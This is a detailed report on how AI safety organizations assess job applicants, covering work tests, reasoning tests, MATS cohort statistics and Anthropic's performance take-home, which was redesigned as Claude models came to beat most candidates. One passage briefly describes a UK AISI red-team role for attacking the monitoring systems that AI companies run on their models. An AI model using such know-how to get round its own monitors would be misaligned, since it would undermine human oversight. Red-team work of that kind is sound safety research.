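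Other parts of the job don't fit in a timed test. A researcher may have to recognize six weeks into a project that it isn't working and drop it, which a test lasting an afternoon can't assess. A test taken alone also doesn't show how someone takes criticism or divides work with colleagues. Coefficient Giving wants its grantmakers to build relationships across a field and to push poorly defined projects forward, and a solo memo is weak evidence of either ability. A test also measures skill on one day, so a newcomer who would be excellent after three months of training can get the same score as someone who has stopped improving.

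Some organizations also consider work that took longer than a timed test. Rethink Priorities' *Our Hiring Process* describes one research job for which candidates submit an article they have written and a data file from a past project before doing a five-hour task. GovAI, a nonprofit that researches how governments and companies should manage AI, has candidates write a detailed agenda for their first two years, according to its *Research Fellow*. An agenda gives better evidence of research taste than a short memo, but a candidate with well-informed friends can get a lot of help with it.

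### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts, people who could investigate almost any question relevant to its grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who now leads the funder's AI governance and policy team, describes how the hiring went in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019).

Open Philanthropy's hiring process had a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial. Muehlhauser doesn't give the total number of applicants, but more than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the organization's mission. He counts 58 people as the best performers on the tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, and also hired a fifth person without a trial because their tests were so good.

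Two of the three tests were adaptations of tests by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years and knew what good answers looked like. The third was new and simulated the evaluation of a potential grant. Muehlhauser thought the GiveWell tests were fairer and more reliably informative, but less relevant to the work. The new test gave some indication of who would suit the job, but it may have overly favored people who already knew particular ideas. The team had expected this problem but didn't have time to write a better test.

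The two kinds of test had opposite weaknesses, and it isn't obvious which an employer should prefer. An old test that graders mark consistently can predict performance better than a new one that is closer to the job, because inconsistent marking limits how well any test can predict. GiveWell's long experience with its tests probably mattered more than it seemed.

Even after three tests and an interview, Open Philanthropy usually didn't have a good idea of who would suit the role until about two months into the trial. But almost everyone in the trial had presumably done very well on the tests, so range restriction would have hidden much of the tests' value.

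Muehlhauser's explanation is that much of the work, including evaluating past grants, was new to Open Philanthropy, so it had no finished examples to show and couldn't say precisely what good work would look like. More grading wouldn't have solved this, because a scoring guide can't be better than the employer's idea of the job. He concluded that the organization needed to define the work better and write training materials. He also expected the tests to need several more rounds of trials, and the organization contracted a few people to help.

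Blind grading didn't produce as diverse a group as Open Philanthropy wanted, which Muehlhauser attributes mainly to the applicant pool. Of the 58 best performers, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in the organization's existing networks. This fits his worry that one test rewarded familiarity with certain ideas, but doesn't prove it, because he doesn't give the equivalent figure for all applicants. People in those networks may also have been better suited to the job.

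### The recruiters' defense of work tests

Open Philanthropy kept its tests despite these problems. In 2018, Karnofsky told potential applicants in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* that in most cases the organization gave more attention to test performance than to CVs. Hunt later explained the reasons at length.

Hunt's main claim is that impressive résumés are surprisingly poor predictors of test scores. That is good evidence that résumés and tests measure different things, although only people who had passed a basic screen took the tests, which would weaken the relationship between résumés and scores. It doesn't show which better predicts job performance. Hunt gives no figures on whether people with high scores later did better work, and neither does the 2026 account by Phil Zealley, who leads recruiting at Coefficient Giving.

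Hunt also argues that a test gives applicants a realistic preview of the job. Some withdrew because they found the test boring, and she thinks it is better for them to find this out before they are hired. The benefit is probably real but small, since fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew from the much longer 2018 process.

Fairness is a stronger argument for work tests. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), Zealley said the organization put a lot of weight on anonymized tests to avoid favoring people with prior connections. He believed only a minority of hires came through referrals or active networking, though he had no specific data. An anonymous memo is one of the few parts of a hiring process where outsiders can compete with insiders on nearly equal terms, as long as the task doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

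Hunt accepts that the process is slow and that some good candidates take other offers before it ends. She would rather lose someone suitable than hire without the right information, because a bad hire hurts both sides. This makes sense when an organization has many strong applicants, but it is less convincing now that Coefficient Giving calls people its biggest bottleneck and says it has more promising grants than it can evaluate. Every good candidate it loses leaves some of those grants unexamined.

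### What Coefficient Giving does now

Coefficient Giving says it now uses one or two paid tests for most roles, down from three in the 2018 hiring round. The written test usually comes right after the application, before any interview. A test might take five hours. Staff grade most tests without knowing who wrote them, although later tests may be partly or fully in person. Coefficient Giving says early tests check basic skills such as writing but allow different good answers. Because language models have made writing harder to assess, it is redesigning tests around judgment in complex situations and trying formats such as video.

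It sometimes reuses tests from year to year, and may let returning applicants skip a stage based on an earlier score. Reusing a test helps graders mark consistently because they have already seen many answers to the same task, an advantage GiveWell's tests had in 2018. The risk is that the task leaks, or that returning applicants have had a year to think about it.

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving was recruiting for five teams in AI governance, biosecurity and other areas through a single process. Most of the jobs didn't require technical expertise. A shared test suits this kind of round because the teams want much the same general skills, but specialist knowledge has to be tested at later stages.

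Other groups use tests to consider a wider range of people. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, prefers candidates with experience in the US government or in AI. In *Researchers / Senior Researchers*, it tells people without that background to apply anyway because its process will test the relevant skills.

### Adding a general reasoning test

EAF based its process partly on a 2016 update of Schmidt and Hunter's meta-analysis, which ranked general mental ability first as a predictor of job performance and work tests much lower than the 1998 version had. EAF still included work tests, partly because Open Philanthropy relied on them. The 66 applicants for its two jobs also took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a roughly 40-minute test of finding the missing piece of a visual pattern.

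After the hiring round, EAF was more convinced that work tests and reasoning tests should be important parts of its process. It learned a lot from the work tests that it hadn't learned in the first stage, and the reasoning test seemed to predict performance in later stages better than the long application form did.

EAF's samples are too small to support strong conclusions. Among about nine research candidates, work test scores had a correlation of 0.39 with reasoning test scores and −0.51 with application form scores. Among about seven operations candidates, the figures were 0.58 and 0.59. A 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.39 among nine people runs from about −0.37 to 0.84, so the true correlation could be negative. EAF says it can't tell how well any of its measures predict performance at work. Its increased confidence rests on the staff's impression that the tests were informative,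 and on some agreement between one selection stage and the next.

Later research has also changed the evidence EAF relied on. Sackett and colleagues estimate that cognitive tests and work samples predict job performance almost equally well, so there is no longer much reason to prefer a reasoning test for its accuracy. It is cheaper, though, because software can mark it.

Applicants for GovAI's three-month fellowship who pass the written application take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes before the paid work test, according to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Candidates for its two-year research posts also take a reasoning assessment first. These tests make more sense for an early-career fellowship, where most CVs are thin, than for experienced researchers, whose past work is much better evidence.

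### The MATS research-taste test

The tenth MATS cohort produced the largest published set of results from a written work test in AI safety. Many empirical streams opted in to a research-taste test, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction through what MATS called the "nanobot scenario". Of the 791 empirical applicants who reached the streams, 393 took the test. Each received a score for each of two parts, a final score and a label for their overall level.

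MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares applicants' scores on the test with whether any stream ranked them, which meant an offer or a place on the waiting list. The test scores had an AUC of 0.634 (confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694), and the composite scores from the same applicants' written applications had an AUC of 0.624 (0.557 to 0.690). The intervals overlap almost completely, so neither score was clearly better at predicting rankings.

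| Level on the test | Applicants | Ranked by a stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 26 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 49 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 19 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 6 | 12% |

The table leaves out 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI. Among the rest, groups with better test results did better, and the top group did about four times as well as the bottom one. But most applicants were in the two middle groups, where the test made little difference. Rejecting everyone in the bottom group would have removed 14% of the applicants in the table and lost six of the 100 whom streams ranked. Accepting only the top group would have lost 74 of those 100.

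The correlation between the test and the composite was only 0.03. Range restriction lowers it, since the composite had already decided who reached the streams, but correcting for a cutoff at the top 40% would raise it only to about 0.05. Both scores predicted rankings better than chance, so the low correlation probably means that the test measures something the application misses, rather than that one of the scores is mostly noise.

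MATS concludes that the test isn't redundant but doesn't add dramatic value, though MATS may be underrating the gain. If both scores follow bell curves with equal spread among ranked and unranked applicants, and are uncorrelated within each group, adding them with about equal weight would give an AUC of about 0.68, a useful improvement for one extra test.

MATS also warns that the test's AUC is probably too high for the whole population, because test-takers had better applications than those who didn't take the test, with an average composite of 2.68 against 2.25. This doesn't follow, because the AUC only compares test-takers with each other, and the test was almost unrelated to the composite. The difference does mean that the result may not apply to the streams that chose not to use the test, whose mentors may look for other things.

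A bigger problem with the outcome is that the test scores may have influenced the rankings, as the language model's recommendations may have. MATS observes that streams disregarded the high scores of applicants flagged for misusing AI, which implies that mentors could see the test results.

Rankings also don't measure how good someone's research turns out to be. A strong applicant to a popular stream can easily go unranked, and mentors' choices depend on their taste. If an applicant judged the hypothetical project as the mentors would have, they might be a good researcher, or they might only share the mentors' views about which research matters.

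To find out, MATS would need mentors to rate how well fellows chose their questions and experiments, ideally without having seen the scores. It would have these ratings only for the people it accepted, so range restriction and small numbers would make a single cohort's results hard to interpret.

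## Coding and machine-learning engineering assessments

Applicants for technical alignment jobs usually have to write code as well as memos, because most empirical alignment research consists of running experiments on language models. Employers test coding with automatically scored platform tests, live programming, exercises on a model's code, and take-homes that last several hours. Many employers use more than one, and METR may set both a code screen and take-homes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives candidates for technical roles one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test.

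### Timed platform tests

FAR.AI's programming assessment now takes 72 minutes, down from the 90 listed in an earlier advertisement, *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*. CodeSignal's test, which MATS gave to applicants for its seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, also has a 90-minute limit. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) describes the test as one project with four levels, each of which adds requirements to the code the candidate has already written.

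In an invented example, the candidate builds a record of experiment results:

1. Write functions that add a run with its score, look up a run's score, and delete a run.
2. Add a function that lists the ten best runs whose names begin with given letters, with ties in alphabetical order.
3. Let a run have several scores, one for each repetition. Looking up a run now returns the average, and runs with a single score must behave as before.
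4. Attach a time to every operation, and add a function that returns the average a run had at any earlier moment, even if the user has since deleted it.

The obvious design for the first level, which stores one number under each name, also works for the second. At the third level, the candidate has to replace each number with a list, and the fourth needs a history of changes, which the first design did not keep. A candidate who copied the lookup into the ranking function, instead of writing it once, has to find and fix every copy at each change.

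CodeSignal expects 15 to 20 lines of code by the end of the first level and 110 to 160 by the end of the fourth. Its time estimates for the levels add up to between 90 and 165 minutes, so only a fast candidate will finish within the time limit. Software tests the code and gives credit for each test passed, so a half-finished level still earns points. Nobody has to read the code, so a clear structure improves the score only if it helps the candidate work faster.

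The test does not cover complex algorithms or third-party libraries, including the ones researchers use to train models. It mostly measures fluency, care with unusual inputs, and the ability to change one's own code under time pressure. In *Advice/Preparation for CodeSignal Industry Coding Framework Test & Reflections*, joshnroy, a software engineer who got all 600 points with 20 minutes left, gives a similar list.

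Practice probably affects results too. *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026*, by the interview coach deepsunai (2026), reports that Anthropic uses a 90-minute CodeSignal screen, which recently grew from four levels to six. The coach heard this from clients, one of whom had drilled a standard database problem until she knew it thoroughly. Extra levels would help separate the fastest candidates, but some of them will be fast because they have seen similar problems.

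Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, also required applicants to its MLAB2 boot camp to take a commercial test from the company Triplebyte, according to the forum post *Resources For the Redwood Research Triplebyte Test*. For its technical jobs, Redwood asks for experience in machine learning and software engineering.

### Live programming and model exercises

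In a live programming interview, the candidate solves a problem while an interviewer watches and asks questions. Imbue, an AI company, describes its version in *Our technical hiring process* (2023). The interview covers programming fundamentals, and candidates get credit for readable code. They can't use coding assistants, but they can do a take-home instead of the interview. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, holds a coding interview soon after the application and leaves its take-home until the end.

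An interviewer can see whether a candidate tests small pieces of code, and whether they read an error message properly or guess. Software that checks only the final answer misses this. But the score in a live interview depends more on who is interviewing, and some good programmers do badly when someone is watching.

Most safety teams also run the standard technical rounds for machine learning jobs, according to a 2026 interview guide by Yong and Joseph, a machine learning researcher and a program manager at the AI safety nonprofit Constellation. They tell candidates to review training dynamics, optimization and basic model architecture. Teams might test these subjects by having candidates write one component of a language model or find the bug in a training script.

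A candidate might be asked to implement attention, the component that combines information from different positions in a text. A model that learns to predict the next word may only use the words before it, so the code has to block information from later positions. If the candidate forgets this, the program still runs, and the training error drops unusually low because the model has access to the word it is supposed to predict. When the model generates text, there is no next word to copy, so it produces nonsense.

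An automated test can change the last word of a text and check that the model's outputs for earlier positions stay the same, which catches a language model that wrongly uses later words to predict earlier ones. The test can't easily show whether the candidate would have distrusted a prediction error that was too low. That suspicion is a large part of running experiments well, and an interviewer can ask about it directly.

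### Take-homes in research engineering

A take-home test gives candidates more time, their own tools and a task closer to the job. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, uses one that takes 2 to 2.5 hours and resembles its daily work, according to its *Careers at Apollo* page. In its advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo says its interviews include no general coding puzzles and suggests that candidates prepare by building tests of AI agents in Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. Epoch AI pays candidates for a take-home of 5 to 10 hours and grades it anonymously. Neel Nanda's MATS stream has asked applicants for about 12 hours of research, according to MATS guidance.

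Anthropic preferred a take-home test to a live interview for performance engineers partly because these engineers rarely have to finish coding work in under an hour. Having several hours also gives candidates time to read unfamiliar code and build debugging tools.

A person usually has to judge part of the result. Kaplan-Moss, a software engineer who writes about hiring, suggests asking for tests and documentation with the code, since both are part of finishing a job. He limits the work to three hours, gives candidates at least a week to submit it, and follows up with an interview. Holloway's *Take-homes*, a general hiring guide, recommends asking candidates to criticize their own work and describe what they would do with more time. This suits research engineering, where much of the job is choosing the next experiment. It also helps the interviewer see whether candidates understand the code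 they submitted.

UK AISI's *Control Red Team* advertisement is for people to attack the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own models. UK AISI asks applicants for clean, documented code that others can reuse and the ability to criticize how far an experiment supports a safety claim. A 90-minute platform test isn't enough because it barely measures either skill, but a good take-home can test both.

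### CodeSignal scores and mentors' ratings

MATS has the only published evidence from AI safety on whether a coding assessment predicts later performance. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they were admitted and, for those admitted, with their mentors' ratings. The comparison with ratings uses a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings of the same people agree. The last column adds approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the sample sizes.

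| Cohort | Applicants | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with ratings | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.709 | 57 | −0.106 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.703 | 70 | −0.184 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.783 | 71 | +0.022 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

CodeSignal scores predicted admission fairly well but did not predict mentors' ratings. MATS calls this a paradox and, after three cohorts, a robust finding. When MATS considered all the application data together in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the weight on CodeSignal was also small or negative in every cohort.

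The first half of the result is partly circular, because CodeSignal scores helped determine who was selected in these cohorts. MATS also gave a score of zero to applicants it had flagged for cheating. If 5% of the rejected applicants had such zeros, an AUC of 0.70 among everyone else would rise to about 0.715.

MATS used a custom CodeSignal test in its tenth cohort. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that, among 676 applicants who reached the streams, the test predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.606. Adding it to the composite raised the AUC by only 0.011, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.039. These applicants had already passed a screen, so the test's AUC isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

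The seventh and ninth MATS cohorts are each too small to rule out a modest positive correlation between CodeSignal scores and ratings. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so among people MATS admitted, a higher CodeSignal score almost certainly didn't go with much better ratings.

### Why applicants may differ from fellows

The correlations among fellows are a poor guide to those among applicants, but simple range restriction isn't the main reason. An AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 implies that the standard deviation of fellows' scores was roughly 90% of the standard deviation of applicants' scores.

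The compensating strengths of people admitted despite a low score matter much more. Suppose MATS admits the applicants with the highest overall judgment of their whole application. Let $r$ be the correlation between test scores and later ratings among all applicants, $c$ the correlation between test scores and the overall judgment, and $s$ the correlation between that judgment and later ratings. If all three measures follow bell curves, the correlation among fellows is

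$$r_{\text{fellows}} = \frac{r - kcs}{\sqrt{(1 - kc^2)(1 - ks^2)}}$$

Here $k$ is the proportion by which selection reduces the variance of the judgment. MATS admitted about 11% of the applicants in the table, which gives $k = 0.83$. The AUCs imply that $c$ is about 0.43 on average. Nobody knows $s$, but a value of 0.5 would mean that MATS selects quite well.

With those values, a test that correlates at 0.2 with performance among all applicants would correlate at about 0.03 among fellows. A test that correlates at 0.1 among all applicants would correlate at about −0.09 among fellows, which matches the pooled data. Based on the pooled interval, the correlation among applicants could be between about 0 and 0.22. If MATS's selection is weaker, with $s = 0.3$, the range is about −0.09 to 0.15.

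The data therefore fit a useless or weakly useful test, but not a strong one. Even the top of the range, 0.22, rises only to 0.28 after the usual correction for noisy ratings, which is below the average of 0.33 for work samples.

The separate ratings also fit this explanation. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS describes the correlations between CodeSignal scores and these four ratings as small and inconsistent, but those for mission alignment are all negative (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), with a pooled value of about −0.25 and an interval that excludes zero. Strong programmers may care less about AI safety, but it seems at least as likely that applicants with little involvement in the field needed better test scores to be admitted.

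None of the four scores measures programming on its own. Research execution comes closest, and its correlations with CodeSignal were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating, although good researchers may simply be good at several things. Either way, an employer can't use these ratings to find out whether someone can build experiments quickly. The comparison with CodeSignal also leaves out 77 of the 275 rated fellows because they had no test score.

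MATS's analysis recommends dropping or de-emphasizing CodeSignal. The data support no longer using the score to rank applicants who are already strong, since a few extra points evidently made very little difference. They can't show that MATS would have done as well with typical low scorers, because the low scorers it admitted had other strengths. MATS could find out more by giving the test to a whole cohort of applicants and hiding the scores from everyone who makes admissions decisions. Low scorers would then be much less likely to have been chosen for strengths that offset their scores, and applicants would do no more work than before.

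### The five-hour take-home

Anthropic and OpenAI set a research engineering test for their joint MATS stream. The stream reviewed about 600 applicants and invited roughly 80 to 112 of them to take the test. Among 87 people, test scores were almost unrelated to the MATS composite. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* also compares the test scores with other earlier scores for the same people.

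| Earlier score | Rank correlation with take-home | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | +0.15 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| CodeSignal | +0.15 | −0.08 to 0.36 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| MATS composite | +0.05 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Soft skills | −0.09 | −0.29 to 0.12 |
| Mathematics | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.05 |

All the intervals include zero. CodeSignal's correlation is slightly higher than the composite's, but the sampling error on each is about 0.11, so the difference means very little. MATS interprets the CodeSignal result inconsistently, concluding in its detailed analysis that the test captures something narrowly technical that other engineering tests also capture, but citing the same figure in its overview as no signal.

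Compensating strengths probably lower these correlations too. They may also explain the unexpected finding that higher mathematics scores predicted worse take-homes. The AUC of the mathematics score for an above-median take-home was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.46). Applicants who reached this stage mainly on mathematical ability may well have been weaker engineers than the others.

Even so, two accurate tests of engineering ability should agree more closely than this. Either five hours of research engineering requires different skills from 90 minutes of general programming, or at least one of the scores is noisy.

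The take-home clearly influenced the mentors' decisions. The six people who got offers averaged 31.8 points, while the 80 whom the stream rejected after the test averaged 22.2. But 29% of those 80 were ranked by at least one stream, presumably a different one, so a score too low for these mentors did not always deter others. Nobody has published a comparison of take-home scores with later ratings, and one based on six offers would show almost nothing.

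### The case for a minimum bar

A coding test can be worth using just to screen out people who can't do the job, even if scores among those who pass are unrelated to their performance ratings. Researchers below a certain level of programming skill can't get experiments to work, but above that level, extra speed may make little difference to their research.

Suppose 30% of applicants can't build an experiment unaided, and a test fails 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Among those who pass, the share who can't build an experiment falls to about 9%. The employer loses a tenth of the capable applicants but doesn't have to read any code. In its analysis of ratings, MATS similarly concludes that selection in general can at best identify the people least likely to succeed, because fine ranking near the top is largely guesswork.

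Some employers have described engineering skill as a threshold. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), a post by an Anthropic employee, calls being a great software engineer a hard requirement, whereas experience with distributed systems or machine learning papers is only desirable. Its suggested test is whether someone could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library. That is a much higher bar than a 90-minute platform test can check.

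The main weakness of this argument is that nobody has published evidence on where the threshold lies, and coding agents have probably moved it. Apollo Research wants people who use AI tools and coding agents fluently every day, and UK AISI lists proficiency with them as highly desirable. Someone who can't write 130 lines in 90 minutes without help may now be able to build a working experiment, but they still have to notice when its result is wrong. A minimum standard for debugging and checking results therefore seems easier to defend than one for speed. CodeSignal now sells tests that candidates take with AI agents. According to HRTechEdge's *CodeSignal launches agentic AI coding assessments*, these assess how candidates understand a problem, use the tools and check the output.

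### What MATS changed

MATS had already replaced the standard CodeSignal test with a custom version, the "MATS Chatbot Service", for summer 2026. The analysis recommending that MATS drop or de-emphasize CodeSignal came out that May, in time for the autumn cohort. MATS's *Autumn 2026* still lists coding assessments among the evaluations applicants may have to complete but doesn't name the test, so it isn't clear whether MATS followed the recommendation.

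The change is clearer for winter 2027, for which applications closed on 6 September 2026. MATS says empirical applicants who reach the work test now take a coding assessment of three to five hours, which is at least twice as long as the old test. MATS still tests code, but in a format closer to a take-home. Nobody can tell whether the longer test predicts mentor ratings better until mentors have rated the winter fellows, who start in January 2027.

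## A take-home test redesigned as AI models learned to pass it

Coding agents can now do much of the work in a take-home test, and Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how this affected one of its own. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume (2026) describes writing a test for performance engineers, who make AI models train and run faster on the company's chips, and then having to redesign it twice. Anthropic hires these engineers for work across the company, not specifically for alignment research.

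The case still matters for safety teams because they also set take-homes lasting a few hours, and their candidates can use the same models. Software gives each submission to Hume's test a single score, so he could run a new model on the test and see how many applicants it beat. That comparison is harder for a safety team whose staff read each submission for clear code and sound reasoning, so its test could stop working without anyone noticing.

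In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and didn't have enough performance engineers for its new chips. Hume asked on Twitter for people to email the company, and more promising candidates replied than it could interview, so he wrote the test in two weeks.

### The task

Candidates get a working but slow program for an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in software. They rewrite it to produce the same output in fewer clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The chip resembles the ones Google makes for AI and can carry out many operations in each cycle, but only if the program packs them together.

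The blog post *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) describes the version of the task that Anthropic later made public. The data is a tree of 2,047 numbers in 11 levels, with one number at the top and two branches leading down from each to the next level. Each of 256 inputs starts at the top. The program combines the input with the number there, scrambles the result with a fixed formula, and goes left if the result is even and right if it is odd. It does this 16 times for each input, returning to the top after the lowest level.

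The supplied program takes 147,734 cycles. Processing many inputs at once is the obvious improvement, since no input depends on another, but the chip can read only two numbers from main memory per cycle. With 256 inputs and 16 steps each, the program needs 4,096 reads, which take 2,048 cycles. The arithmetic alone could be done in about 1,092 cycles.

A program can get below this limit because the top four levels of the tree hold only 15 numbers. It can read those once, keep them in the chip's fast memory, and use spare capacity to select the right one at each step. Every input passes through these levels twice, which takes 8 of its 16 steps, so this method removes half of the reads and lowers the limit to about 1,024 cycles.

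### Design aims and the first hires

Hume wanted the test to resemble real work and be fun. He tried to avoid problems that depend on one insight, so that candidates would have many chances to show their ability. To get widely spread scores and rank strong candidates, he needed a problem deep enough that even they wouldn't finish it. He also didn't want the test to require narrow knowledge. Most performance engineers hadn't worked on deep learning at the time, so he chose a task unrelated to it.

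The first version of the test lasted four hours, and candidates could use AI, although Anthropic generally bars it from take-homes unless the instructions say otherwise. Candidates first found a bug, then split the work across the chip's processing cores, and then chose which of its other features to exploit. Many kept working past the four hours because they were enjoying themselves.

More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Several of the team's best engineers joined straight from undergraduate study, and Hume says their test results gave the company the confidence to hire them.

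Hume gives only anecdotal evidence for his claim that the test is predictive. One person in the Twitter group scored far above everyone else, joined in February 2024, and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Hume doesn't compare scores with later performance across all the hires. The undergraduates are also weak evidence, because he mentions the ones who did well but not how many other high scorers disappointed. Their success does suggest that the test found people a CV screen would have missed.

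Anthropic could make the comparison, but with only dozens of hires and range restriction among them, it might not settle much.

### Claude Opus 4 and a harder starting point

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human's four-hour result.

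When candidates can use AI, the model's score becomes the minimum, because anyone who would do worse can submit the model's answer instead. The test is still useful as long as the best candidates score higher than the model. Anthropic hired only a small share of those who took the test, so it mainly needed to tell the strongest candidates apart, and Hume says it still could with this test.

Hume used Claude Opus 4 to find the point where the model began to struggle, and made that the starting point for version two. Candidates now received a program that took 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the original, according to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the code. He also added features to the chip and removed the part about multiple cores, which Claude had already solved. He cut the time limit from four hours to two because the longer sessions were hard to schedule and were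 delaying hiring by weeks.

### Claude Opus 4.5 matches the best human result

The second version of the test lasted several months. Then Hume watched a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 work on it in Claude Code. The model reached the pass mark in under an hour and stopped because it had concluded that the limit on memory reads allowed no further progress. Most people reach the same conclusion. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, and it then found a way around the limit. After two hours, its score matched the best human score for that time, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

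Anthropic published these cycle counts for models working from version two's starting program. A harness here is software that lets a model spend much more computation on a problem than in an ordinary session.

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary Claude Code session, about equal to the best human two-hour result |
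| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

Claude Opus 4's score is just above the 2,048 cycles that a program needs if it reads every tree value from main memory, so the model probably never got around that limit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stalled at almost the same score in *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, where a program had it repeatedly modify the best solutions found so far. It reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour, for $3, and barely improved over the next two hours. High scores on version two therefore seem to have depended a good deal on one insight, a dependence Hume had originally wanted to avoid.

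### The options Hume considered

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. Others suggested passing only people who did substantially better than Claude Code could alone. Hume objected that people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while the model starts optimizing almost at once. A candidate trying to direct it would always be behind, and might do best to just watch.

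Version two had already worked a little like that proposal, since everyone started roughly where Claude Opus 4 struggled. It succeeded because strong candidates could still get further in two hours. They no longer could with Claude Opus 4.5, although people still did better when they had unlimited time. Anthropic says the best human solution it has received scores substantially better than any result in the table, but doesn't say by how much. A much longer test might therefore have worked, but it would have taken far more of every applicant's time. Hume wasn't ready to accept that people only have an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours.

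Much of the engineers' work is now hard debugging, designing systems, checking that systems are correct and simplifying code that Claude wrote. Hume says these skills are also difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. Safety engineers need many of the same skills, so their employers probably face the same problem.

### From a realistic problem to unfamiliar puzzles

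Hume based his first attempt at a new problem on one of the harder optimizations he had done at Anthropic. Candidates had to turn the rows of a table into columns without accessing the same bank (section) of memory several times at once. Claude helped him build the test in under a day. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation instead of the data. After Hume changed the problem to block that approach, the model missed the most efficient solution, but it solved the problem when he gave it a larger reasoning budget.

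He concluded that he had picked the wrong kind of problem. Engineers have struggled with this one on many kinds of hardware, so the model's training data covers it well. The same is probably true of most realistic problems, because someone has usually written about anything that comes up often at work.

The replacement therefore consists of puzzles like those in Zachtronics programming games. In one of these games, *Shenzhen I/O*, the player writes programs for chips that each hold only about ten instructions. Hume's candidates try to solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible, using only a tiny instruction set. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle he tried on it, and he had colleagues check that people less familiar with the puzzles than he was could still do better than the model.

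The test comes with no debugging tools, only code that checks whether a solution is valid. Candidates can add print statements to their programs or have a coding model write an interactive debugger in a few minutes, even if the model can't solve the puzzle itself. The test partly measures how much effort candidates put into building tools.

Hume thinks chance may affect these scores less, because the test has more independent parts. The formula for averaging two graders extends to this case. If scores on any two puzzles correlate at 0.3, the total over five puzzles has a reliability of

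$$\frac{5 \times 0.3}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.68$$

compared with 0.3 for a single puzzle.

He reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues outscored every candidate. Both results are reassuring, but neither shows how well the people hired will perform. A test also adds less information when its scores closely match what a review of past work would show.

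The new puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have," Hume writes. The original was already a simplification. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post about the public version, calls it an "OK proxy" for compiler work and notes that every instruction takes one cycle and that the program never has to branch.

Moving from a job task towards a test of general problem-solving may not make the assessment much less accurate, since work samples and cognitive ability tests predict performance about equally well on average. But the puzzles may favor people who play this kind of game, which is the sort of narrow advantage Hume wanted to exclude.

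The best argument for the puzzles is that an employer needs people for the work that models can't do, so it should test candidates on tasks that models fail. But Claude Opus 4.5 probably failed the puzzles because the instructions were strange, whereas a model may fail to debug a real training run because the evidence is spread across many systems. People who are good at one of these tasks aren't necessarily good at the other.

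### The public version since January 2026

Anthropic released the original problem in January 2026 with no time limit, and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to email the company. The solution in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, dated 9 February, takes 1,218 cycles, fewer than Claude Opus 4.5's best. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, someone who at first didn't understand the terms in the problem reached 1,474 cycles with a chatbot as a teacher.

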